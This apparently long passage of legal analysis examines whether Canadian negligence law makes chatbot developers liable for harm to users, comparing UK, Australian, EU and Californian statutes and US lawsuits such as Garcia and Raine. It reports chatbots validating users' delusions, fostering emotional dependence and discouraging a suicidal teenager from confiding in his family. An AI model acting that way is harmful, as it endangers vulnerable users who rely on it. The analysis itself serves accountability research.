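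Even on a generous reading, a claimant cannot save a weak claim by saying that helpful evidence may turn up later. The boy would therefore have to state what the company did and knew, which is difficult when the company holds most of the records. He could draw on his own conversations, published safety tests and documents released in the American lawsuits.

If the judge strikes the claim because no duty could exist, that is a decision on the law, and it will count against later claimants. If the judge refuses to strike it, the company can still argue at trial that it owed no duty, with evidence about how the chatbot works and what the claimant could expect from it. An appeal court may also overturn that refusal before trial, as in the West Nile case, where a motion judge let the claim against Ontario proceed but the Court of Appeal struck it out. If the parties settle after a refusal, the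 court won't decide whether the duty exists.

### Three claims about addictive products

The Ontario school boards' case against social media companies shows how a new duty can survive a motion to strike. Four boards, including Toronto's, sued in March 2024, seeking more than $4 billion in total. The companies lost their motion to strike before Justice Leiper. In Ontario, a company generally needs permission to appeal such a ruling because it does not end the case. No appeal ruling appears to have followed. As a direct user, the boy in claim A has an easier argument than the boards.

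In *Atlantic Lottery v Babstock* (2020), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck out a claim about video lottery terminals. Douglas Babstock and Fred Small wanted to represent people in Newfoundland and Labrador who had paid to play the machines, which they said were deceptive and inherently addictive. They asked for the lottery corporation's profits instead of compensation for individual injuries, so that they would not have to prove how each player had suffered. All nine judges agreed that the negligence claim could not succeed, because a defendant is liable for harm it causes, not merely for exposing people to a risk. They split five to four over whether a separate contract claim could continue.

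*Babstock* would be a serious obstacle to a class action on behalf of everyone who had used a chatbot designed to keep people talking. Users who had suffered no injury could not claim the company's subscription revenue because it had been careless. Injured users could sue, but a judge would have to consider each person's history and how the chatbot affected them, which would make a class action harder to manage. The boy would not face these problems if he sued for his own injury.

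The Quebec class action over the video game Fortnite got further than the one in *Babstock*. Parents alleged that the game had harmed their children by making them dependent on it, and that its maker, Epic Games, had given no warning. In December 2022, Justice Sylvain Lussier of the Quebec Superior Court authorised the class action. Epic had objected that experts had not settled whether video game addiction was a recognised disorder. The judge thought the families had an arguable case despite this uncertainty, and remarked that the harmful effects of tobacco had not been recognised overnight either.

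A claimant in a Canadian chatbot case could use that answer against a company that says the science on emotional dependence is too new. But the threshold for authorising a class action in Quebec is low, and the judge did not find that Fortnite is addictive or that Epic was liable. He also had no reason to apply the Anns/Cooper test, since Quebec law has no separate duty stage. The ruling is therefore more useful on how much scientific evidence a claimant needs at the outset than on whether a developer owes a duty elsewhere in Canada.

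Chatbot users who were injured or followed bad advice do not appear to have brought a class action in Canada. The Canadian class actions launched against AI companies in 2025 came from rightsholders, who mainly alleged copyright infringement, and *2025 Snapshot Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that no court had certified any of them by February 2026. If users bring one outside Quebec, the judge will test the alleged duty of care before certifying it, using the same standard as on a motion to strike. An individual claim could reach the duty question sooner, because the judge would not also have to decide whether thousands of users' claims should proceed together.

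## Breach, causation and damage once a duty exists

If the boy in claim A sues in Canada and the judge accepts that the company owed him a duty of care, he still has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused his injury. Causation will probably be the hardest part of his case, because teenagers in distress harmed themselves before chatbots existed.

### How much care is reasonable

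In *Ryan v Victoria* (1999), a motorcyclist crashed when his front tyre caught in the gap beside a railway track on a city street. The railway companies had followed the safety regulations, but the Supreme Court of Canada still found them negligent. It explained that judges consider how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, and the burden or cost of preventing it.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a chatbot company $5 million a year and prevent five injuries a year worth $2 million each. Leaving it out would be hard to defend, because the safeguard would prevent $10 million of harm. If it would prevent only one such injury, the company would have a better argument. Any loss of usefulness to other users also weighs against the safeguard. Canadian judges do not decide cases by this arithmetic alone, and nobody will have figures this precise.

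The judge would assess the company's conduct, not the chatbot's. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024), written by a committee of lawyers, computer scientists, engineers and a doctor, advises against comparing an AI system with a reasonable person. It warns that such a comparison could make companies liable however careful they had been. One harmful reply therefore does not prove carelessness, and the boy would have to identify something the company should have done differently.

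### Evidence of what a reasonable developer does

Testing before release is a good place for the plaintiff to start. Some developers already publish results from long simulated conversations about self-harm, so a company that tested only single messages would have to explain why. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the standing instructions used on its website greatly improved how the model handled long conversations. Written instructions cost very little, so a company that knew they would bring such an improvement and left them out would probably have fallen below the standard of care.

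Crisis responses are also fairly easy to assess, because leading companies already direct distressed users to sources of help or to more cautious models. Age checks are harder to weigh against privacy, but a company could reasonably apply its teenage settings to a user who mentions being in Grade 10. The case for limiting long sessions is less clear. Suggesting a break might help, but a sudden cut-off could leave users alone when they most need help, so the judge would want expert evidence.

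A company's own policies can help either side. If its rules told staff to review repeated signs of crisis and nobody did, the boy could use that failure as evidence against the company. But a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires, and judges have reason not to punish it for doing so.

Canada's voluntary code for advanced generative AI, announced in September 2023, commits signatories such as Cohere, IBM and Telus to adversarial testing, human oversight and monitoring. The British Columbia Law Institute lists practices that many countries recommend, including continuous risk assessment, independent validation, record-keeping and updates, and urges judges to look abroad for guidance. These principles are too general to settle most disputes. A commitment to monitoring, for example, does not specify how quickly a company should respond to a flagged conversation. Legislation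 can also be evidence of reasonable care, so the chatbot rules in Bill C-34 would matter if Parliament passed them.

Industry custom helps a judge see which precautions are practical, but it does not decide the case, because a whole industry can be careless. In *ter Neuzen v Korn* (1995), the Supreme Court held that doctors who follow a recognised practice are generally not negligent, unless the practice is "fraught with obvious risks". A developer would want similar protection for technical choices such as its training methods. But a handful of competing companies largely set the AI industry's customs and change them often. One respondent told the institute that actual practice may fall well short of published guidelines.

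A judge would apply the standard of care at the time of the alleged breach, so the fact that most companies had adopted a safeguard by late 2026 would not prove that a company without it in 2024 had been careless.

### The "but for" test and its exception

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Clements v. Clements* (2012) is the leading authority on causation. Joan Clements was riding behind her husband on a motorcycle in wet weather. The bike was about 100 pounds overloaded, and he accelerated to at least 120 km/h in a 100 km/h zone to pass a car. A nail fell out of the rear tyre, which deflated, and the bike crashed, leaving her with a severe brain injury. Nobody disputed that he had been careless, but his expert testified that the crash would have happened anyway.

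A claimant must normally show that, more likely than not, she would not have been injured but for the defendant's negligence. In Clements v Clements, the trial judge thought the wife could not show this because of the limits of accident reconstruction, but he held her husband liable anyway because his carelessness had materially contributed to her injury. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial by seven to two. The majority held that the "but for" test does not require scientific precision and judges should apply it with common sense. A judge may infer causation from the evidence, and the defendant may answer with evidence that the injury would have happened regardless.

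The majority also held that the trial judge should not have used the exception for material contribution to risk. A claimant can rely on that exception if she proves that she would not have been hurt but for the negligence of two or more people, but cannot show which of them caused her injury because each can blame another. In *Cook v Lewis* (1951), for example, two hunters fired at almost the same moment, one of them hit another man, and nobody could tell whose shot it was.

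The exception would not help the boy, because he is suing only one company, and his illness and family troubles are not careless defendants. Even if he had used two companies' chatbots, he would first have to prove that carelessness by one or both, and not his illness, had caused his harm.

English law may develop differently. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why proof of a material contribution to the damage could not be enough in AI cases. A Canadian trial judge who adopted that approach as a general substitute for "but for" causation would be departing from *Clements*.

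### What would have happened with a safer chatbot

The boy has to show that he would have been safe if the company had taken reasonable care, not just if there had been no chatbot. If he would have talked to a carefully designed chatbot for just as many weeks and still harmed himself, his claim fails.

The company's carelessness does not have to be the only cause, or even the main one. In *Athey v Leonati* (1996), a man with a history of back trouble was hurt in two car accidents and later suffered a herniated disc while exercising. The trial judge put the accidents' contribution at 25% and awarded him a quarter of his damages. The Supreme Court awarded him full damages because the accidents were a necessary cause. It added that a defendant need not pay for harm that the claimant's existing condition would have caused anyway. If the boy's depression would probably have kept him out of school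 for a year in any case, the company would not owe him damages for that year.

| Other possible cause | What the company might argue | Evidence that could help the boy |
|---|---|---|
| Depression or another illness | He was already unwell and would have harmed himself anyway | Medical records showing that his condition was stable until the conversations changed |
| Trouble at home or school | A family argument or bullying set off the crisis | Messages in which he planned to tell a parent until the chatbot discouraged him |
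| Social media, videos or other chatbots | He found the harmful ideas elsewhere | A device history showing what he looked at, and when |

Unlike most people with a mental injury, he would have a dated transcript of what he and the chatbot wrote to use as evidence. The company could also run the same messages through a version of the chatbot that had the missing safeguard and see how the replies changed. This would not show how he would have reacted, but it could show whether the safeguard would have worked at all. In *Clements*, the majority repeated an old rule that judges weigh evidence according to which side had the power to produce it. A company that had deleted its records would therefore have a weak basis for objecting to gaps in his proof.

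If he complains about a missing warning, the judge must also decide what he or his parents would have done after reading it. Under *Hollis*, the test is what the actual consumer would have done, not a reasonable one. His parents may sincerely say that they would have taken away his phone, but a judge would be alert to the influence of hindsight on their evidence.

The bystander in claim C would have to prove that the police would probably have prevented the attack if the company had reported the user. That is easier to prove if the company got its information the day before the attack than if it got it about eight months before, as at Tumbler Ridge.

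### What studies of chatbot users have found

The company would probably also dispute that chatbots can cause this kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) found no clear evidence that using chatbots causes any particular mental health problem. It noted that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

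Randomised trials are the best way to separate them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, assigned 981 adults to nine groups for four weeks. Each group used ChatGPT by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice, and talked about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

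That finding is weaker than it looks. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum of five minutes. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the boy's complaint because it compared different chatbot designs. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 had a single conversation.

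Chatbot versions that sought a relationship left people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and made them feel about 10 points more understood. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm versions. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health. This is good evidence that a design choice can make people more attached to a chatbot, but it does not show that the attachment injures them, and the participants were adults in a supervised experiment.

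Other trials are more reassuring. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a trial in which a chatbot built for therapy reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list. But it also cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that identified 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

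The longer studies are observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who stayed heavily engaged reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. But the follow-up survey measured engagement, time with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness may have led people to use the chatbot. The associations were also small, and 63% of the original group did not take part in the follow-up.

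*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious harms. It analyses 185 reports that users, relatives and others sent to a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described deaths by suicide. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, and nobody verified the accounts, so Morrin and colleagues treat them as an early warning, not as proof that chatbots caused the harm.

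### From a group average to one person

Even a perfect study would describe a group, while the judge has to decide about one boy. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 similar teenagers would harm themselves while using a carefully designed chatbot:

- If the number rises to 15 with the careless design, the carelessness explains 5 of the 15 cases, or 33%.
- If it rises to 25, the carelessness explains 15 of the 25, or 60%.

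With no other evidence, a teenager can probably prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm if it more than doubled the risk, and probably cannot otherwise, because only then does the probability that carelessness was the cause exceed 50%. In *Andersen v St. Jude Medical* (2012), a class action over heart valves, an Ontario judge accepted that such an increase could support a presumption of causation, which the defendant could rebut.

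None of the studies above provides such a figure for self-harm, and the trials were far too small to detect rare injuries. If a chatbot seriously injured one user in 10,000, a trial of 981 people would include, on average, about 0.1 cases. A chatbot that comforts most users may also be dangerous for a few, and an average result can hide this. The research therefore neither proves the boy's case nor rules it out, and his transcript and medical history would matter more.

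*Clements* left open whether the usual causation rule should apply when statistics prove that a defendant injured some members of a large group, but nobody can tell which ones. The majority had toxic substances in mind, but a lawsuit by hundreds of families against one chatbot company could raise the same problem.

### Mental injury and remoteness

The boy has a physical injury, but other users may have only a mental one. In *Saadati v Moorhead*, a car crash case, the trial judge awarded $100,000 after family and friends described changes in the claimant's personality and thinking, according to Mondaq's *Saadati v. Moorhead*. An appeal court overturned the award because he had no recognised psychiatric condition, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness* explains that the injury must still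 be "serious and prolonged". A user who felt somewhat sadder when a conversation ended would not meet that standard.

The injury must also not be too remote. In *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), Mustapha saw a dead fly in an unopened bottle of drinking water and developed a serious depressive disorder. The supplier owed him a duty, breached it and in fact caused his illness. He still lost because he had not shown that such an injury was foreseeable in a person of ordinary fortitude. Lo Cicero, in *Supreme Court of Canada says that diagnosis and expert evidence not required*, notes that *Saadati* kept this threshold.

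A chatbot company could argue that an ordinary person would not develop delusions after talking to software. But the Court added in *Mustapha* that the result may differ if the defendant knew the claimant was unusually vulnerable. The water company knew nothing about Mustapha's state of mind, whereas a chatbot may hold weeks of messages about a user's state of mind. As with foreseeability, it is uncertain whether those messages count as the company's knowledge.

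The boy would have less trouble with remoteness. Crisis safeguards exist to prevent self-harm, so the company could hardly argue that self-harm was an unforeseeable result of leaving them out.

### The claimant's share of the blame

A judge can reduce damages if the claimant's own carelessness contributed to the injury. In *Reeves*, the House of Lords halved the damages because the prisoner had taken his own life while of sound mind. The boy would have a good answer to a similar argument, since Canadian courts compare a child's conduct with that of a child of similar age, intelligence and experience. If he was too unwell to look after himself, a judge might make no reduction. A reduction would be more likely if he had deliberately got around a safeguard, though the company might have expected teenagers to try.

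The company could also blame his parents or another business, and the effect would depend on the province. Suppose his damages are $2 million, and the judge finds him 20% at fault, the company 50% and another defendant 30%. In Ontario he could collect $1.6 million from the company, which would then have to recover the other defendant's share itself. In British Columbia, defendants are generally responsible only for their own shares when the claimant is partly at fault, so he could collect only $1 million from the company.

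Even if the woman in claim B proved a duty and reasonable reliance, a judge might still reduce her damages because she had not checked the tax answer.

### The British Columbia Law Institute's proposal on proof

The institute, a law reform body, recommended in 2024 that developers owe a duty similar to that of manufacturers. *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Blue, 2024) explains that the institute's committee rejected both strict liability as the sole solution and the suggestion that AI needs an entirely new law of torts. The committee was more worried about proof, because many companies may contribute to one system, its developers may be unable to explain an output, and they often treat its design as a trade secret. In a Houston lawsuit over teachers dismissed because of a scoring algorithm, the supplier withheld the source code from both the teachers and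 the school district that had used the algorithm.

The British Columbia Law Institute recommended that a judge be able to infer both carelessness and its link to the harm if three conditions are met:

1. The claimant proves that the AI system's output caused the harm.
2. The evidence as a whole neither shows that the defendants took reasonable care nor offers an explanation of the system's behaviour that is consistent with reasonable care.
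3. Because of the system's characteristics, nobody could reasonably expect the claimant to identify the particular act or omission responsible.

A defendant that proved it had taken reasonable care would escape the inference. An earlier draft would also have required the developer of the complete system to explain the system's behaviour before trial or disclose enough information for others to do so. Respondents objected that disclosure might be technically impossible or breach confidentiality agreements, and that a business using someone else's model may understand it no better than the claimant does. The committee dropped the requirement. It also considered the European Commission's proposed presumptions too inflexible.

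The proposal could relieve the boy of having to explain why the chatbot encouraged him, but under the first condition he would still have to prove that the encouragement led him to harm himself. The proposal would be more useful to a patient whose doctor followed a wrong reading from an AI scanning tool, because the link between output and injury is much clearer in that case.

The institute's proposal also goes further than existing law. The institute cites *Clements* in support, but the husband's negligence was not disputed in that case. The proposal would let a judge infer negligence as well, which resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule the Supreme Court abandoned in 1998. The institute replies that judges may still draw inferences from circumstantial evidence, so they could adopt its approach without legislation.

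British Columbia's Ministry of Attorney General helped fund the project and sent an observer. In *AI and Civil Liability* (2024), the Canadian Bar Association's BC branch supported using negligence law for harm caused by AI and asked judges to consider the imbalance of power between the parties. But as of early December 2026, no court or legislature appears to have adopted the recommendation on proof.

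## Statutory duties and rights to sue in other countries

Several legislatures have passed statutes to address harm from online services and AI rather than relying on negligence law alone. Some have created a statutory duty of care, a safety obligation that a regulator usually enforces. Others have created a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the statute. The difference matters to the boy in claim A because a regulator's fine goes to the government, and he may need money for years of treatment.

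### How the UK Online Safety Act works

The British law grew out of a proposal by Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a former civil servant who helped set up the communications regulator, Ofcom. Working with the charity Carnegie UK Trust from 2018, they compared a social network to a workplace or a public building. The owner of a building has to keep the stairs safe, even though they don't control what visitors tell each other. Woods and Perrin similarly wanted social media companies to look for hazards in their own systems, under a regulator's supervision.

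One of their models was the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and lets inspectors step in before anyone gets hurt. Workers cannot sue for breach of the Act's general duties, so an injured worker has to rely on negligence or another law. A duty of this kind protects the public as a whole, much like the duties of the mortgage registrar in *Cooper v Hobart*.

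The government took up the idea in 2019. By the time Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, the single duty of care had become many specific duties. A company must assess the risk that people will come across illegal content on its service, then take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use the service, the company must do the same for some lawful material, including posts that encourage self-harm. A company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as complying.

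Ofcom can demand information, order a company to change its practices and, in serious cases, ask a court to cut off the company's payment providers or block access to its site. It can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but none of that money goes to the people the company's service has hurt.

### Which chatbots the UK Act covers

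Parliament designed the Act mainly for social networks and search engines. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Ofcom thinks the Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* adds that the same rules apply to AI-generated material that someone posts on a social network as to material made by a person.

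The gap became obvious in early 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images. Ofcom investigated the social network X, where Grok also operates. But according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February not to investigate xAI, the company behind the standalone Grok app. Even for chatbots inside services that the Act covers, Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a company's own chatbot is the kind of content that triggers the safety duties.

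The UK's Online Safety Act does not cover all AI chatbots. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that writes its own answers without searching the live internet or letting users share them, which the Act does not cover even if it is as risky as one that the Act does. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on April 29, gave ministers the power to close this gap. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that the 2026 Act also makes individuals criminally liable for failing to comply with certain Ofcom decisions about intimate images. On December 8, the government opened a seven-week consultation on which AI services to cover and what to require of them. It plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027.

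Those regulations may still not cover much of claim A, because the consultation concerns illegal content. A chatbot that encouraged the boy to kill himself might produce illegal content, but weeks of sympathetic replies that deepened his distress may break no criminal law. Many offences also depend on intention, which is hard to attribute to software. Under the Act, the relevant intention is that of the person who controls the automated tool, but a chatbot company will seldom have intended any user to harm himself.

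### Whether British users can sue

The Online Safety Act gives injured users no private right of action. English courts sometimes infer one from a statute, but only if Parliament meant to protect a limited class of people and to let them sue. A detailed enforcement scheme like Ofcom's usually suggests that Parliament did not intend private lawsuits. The Act does require social networks to tell users that they can sue for breach of contract if the company deletes their posts or bans them in breach of its own terms, but it contains no comparable provision for physical injury.

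A British teenager in the boy's position would therefore have to sue in negligence and persuade a judge that the developer owed him a duty at common law. A published Ofcom decision that the company had failed to assess an obvious risk to children would still be useful evidence of carelessness. When a coroner is investigating a child's death, Ofcom can also require a service covered by the Act to supply information about the child's use of it.

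### Australia adds a right to sue

Australia started from much the same model. In September 2026, the government published a draft law that would have left enforcement to the eSafety Commissioner, its online safety regulator. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* put the maximum penalty at A$109.2 million. But the government lacked a majority in the Senate, and the Greens wanted individuals to be able to sue. *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the resulting deal, people can sue individually or in groups when a platform breaches its duty, and a separate complaints body will offer them a faster route. The maximum fine rose to A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue.

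The Senate passed the bill by 36 votes to 23 on November 25, and the House of Representatives approved the final version the same day, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The opposition has promised to repeal it if it wins the 2028 election. Under the September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the duty would begin 12 months after royal assent. Stan also gives a start date about a year away, so nobody is likely to sue under the new law before late 2027.

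The core duty in Australia's law requires online services to "take appropriate action to ensure a safe online environment", as quoted in Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026). The law applies to social networks, games, apps and AI chatbots, but not to low-risk services such as a café's website. Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026) reports that companies must write a risk assessment every year and give users under 18 stronger protection from material about suicide and eating disorders.

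The meaning of "appropriate action" is open to argument, as is the meaning of reasonable care in negligence. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined whether the standard was clear enough and how privacy and cost should affect it.

One Australian amendment closely fits claim A. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, persuaded the government to treat certain chatbot behaviour as harmful to children. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* explains that online services must protect children from chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Children may still use chatbots. An Australian boy could cite this rule instead of persuading a judge that a friendly, attentive design can be dangerous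 in principle. He would still have to prove that the company failed to take appropriate action and that this failure harmed him.

The other two claimants would gain less. A wrong tax answer does not look like harmful material or conduct, so the woman in claim B would probably get nothing. The bystander in claim C might struggle to show that a law about safe online environments protects people from violence on the street. Anyone claiming for mental injury may need something close to a diagnosis, since *Digital duty of care laws* (Taylor, 2026) refers to "recognised psychological harm". Canadian law has been more generous to such claimants since *Saadati*.

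Critics disagree about whether Australia's draft law goes too far. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued on behalf of an American technology think tank that a private right of action would lead to frivolous lawsuits. The law firm Mallesons, in *Digital duty of care*, thought the draft duty was so broad that it might discourage free expression. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) published the opposite complaint, that the draft defined a safe online environment too narrowly and would do little about threats to elections or media freedom.

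Once the Australian right to sue takes effect, a few years of litigation could show whether the prediction about frivolous lawsuits is correct. Either side in a Canadian case could then use the results as the kind of evidence the court called for in *Hamilton-Wentworth*.

### The EU treats software as a product

The European Union has left enforcement of its online safety rules mostly to regulators, but its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) lets injured people claim compensation. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write the rules into its own law. A manufacturer that was not careless is still liable for damage from a defective product, so a claimant does not have to establish a duty of care or a breach.

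Canadian courts have yet to decide whether software is a product, but the directive lists it as one. According to its introductory text, this includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the boy never received a copy of the model. It also could not rely on his account being free if it was using his personal data commercially. Free and open-source software is exempt only if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

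A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A developer can defend itself by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict that defence. It usually cannot avoid liability by proving that the defect appeared only after launch if the cause was an update, or a missing update, within its control.

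Claimants also get help with evidence. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then make certain presumptions, which the company can rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose the evidence it had to | The product was defective |
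| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

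The last of these goes further than the British Columbia Law Institute's proposal, under which the claimant must still prove that the AI's output caused the harm. The directive's introductory text mentions claimants who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system, as the boy would if he had to show why the chatbot encouraged him. It is less clear that the presumption would help with his hardest question, whether he would have harmed himself anyway. That question is hard mostly because of human psychology, which a court might not consider technical or scientific complexity.

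A developer could also argue that a chatbot's replies are information, which the directive does not treat as a product. Europe's highest court had already taken that position on information in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to cover aching joints with grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice, not in the paper. The boy would have to answer, as he would in Canada, that the defect lay in how the company built the chatbot. That argument seems stronger against software that generates the words than against a newspaper that prints them, but no European ruling appears to settle it.

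The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover pure economic loss, so the woman in claim B would have to rely on national law. Any injured individual can claim, so the bystander in claim C could sue even though she never used the product, and the attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But she would have to show that the chatbot itself was defective, and it is hard to describe a failure by staff to call the police as a product defect.

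If the boy had used the study app, he could also sue the company that supplied the model inside it, because the directive covers makers of defective components. He would not need to show a close relationship with that company. Neither business could use a contract to exclude its liability to him.

### Why the EU dropped its AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to accompany the Product Liability Directive and help people who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage. The proposal could have helped them recover losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, if national law allowed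 compensation for those losses.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the EU's lawmakers. Businesses had argued that the new product rules and the EU's AI Act already did enough. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, opposed the withdrawal and thought it would leave companies facing different liability rules in each country. An injured European user now has a strong new claim for bodily harm, but the woman in claim B has no more help from EU law than she had before.

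### California's law on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, imposes specific safety duties and creates a right to sue. It applies to companion chatbots, defined as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Customer-service bots and most video-game characters are exempt. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers users and talks to them about their lives could be covered, because the definition depends on what the system can do and not only on how the company advertises it.

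Under the law as the legislature passed it in 2025, an operator must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
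- take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone who suffers an injury because of a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages equal to their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a company failed to send a 16-year-old 30 required reminders to take a break. His minimum damages would be $30,000 if each missed reminder was a separate violation, but $1,000 if the whole failure was a single violation. If he suffered a serious injury worth $2 million, the minimum would not matter. He would still have to prove that the violation caused his injury, and it may be difficult to show that a reminder would have prevented it.

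The reminder requirement has the same weakness as a common-law duty limited to users whom the company knows to be vulnerable, because an operator that doesn't know a user's age doesn't owe them a reminder. The suicide protocol is more useful to claimants because it also protects adults and teenagers whose age the operator doesn't know. SB 243 preserves other legal claims, so a Californian can sue under the statute and in negligence at the same time.

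AB 316, a companion measure that took effect on the same day, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt* came close to that defence, and the British Columbia tribunal rejected it without such a statute. AB 316 creates no new duty, and a developer may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it or that someone else was partly at fault.

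SB 243 covers operators that offer companion chatbots to users in California, so the boy probably could not sue under it for conversations he had in Ontario. It could still help him prove a breach, because a company that already reminds Californian teenagers to take breaks would struggle to argue in Ontario that such reminders are impractical.

### Garcia and the American negligence claims

American users began suing chatbot companies before these laws took effect. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the service had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship with a chatbot and lacked reasonable protection for children.

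In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (May 2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. She also accepted that Character.AI could be a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to verify users' ages, and not the ideas expressed in it. The claim against Google also survived, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product.

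On the negligence claim, the judge applied Florida law, under which people who create a foreseeable risk generally owe a duty of care to those it threatens. She found that Garcia had alleged enough to meet that test. The companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Character.AI had been careless or had caused the boy's death.

### Raine and the California cases

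*Raine v OpenAI* is closer to claim A. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. He died in April 2025. His parents sued in San Francisco that August, alleging negligence, defective design and failure to warn. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued, and ChatGPT discouraged him from letting his family see how bad things were. OpenAI published its post about safeguards weakening in long conversations on the day his parents sued.

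OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It argued that Adam had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. A Canadian defendant would probably make the same points, mostly under causation and shared fault.

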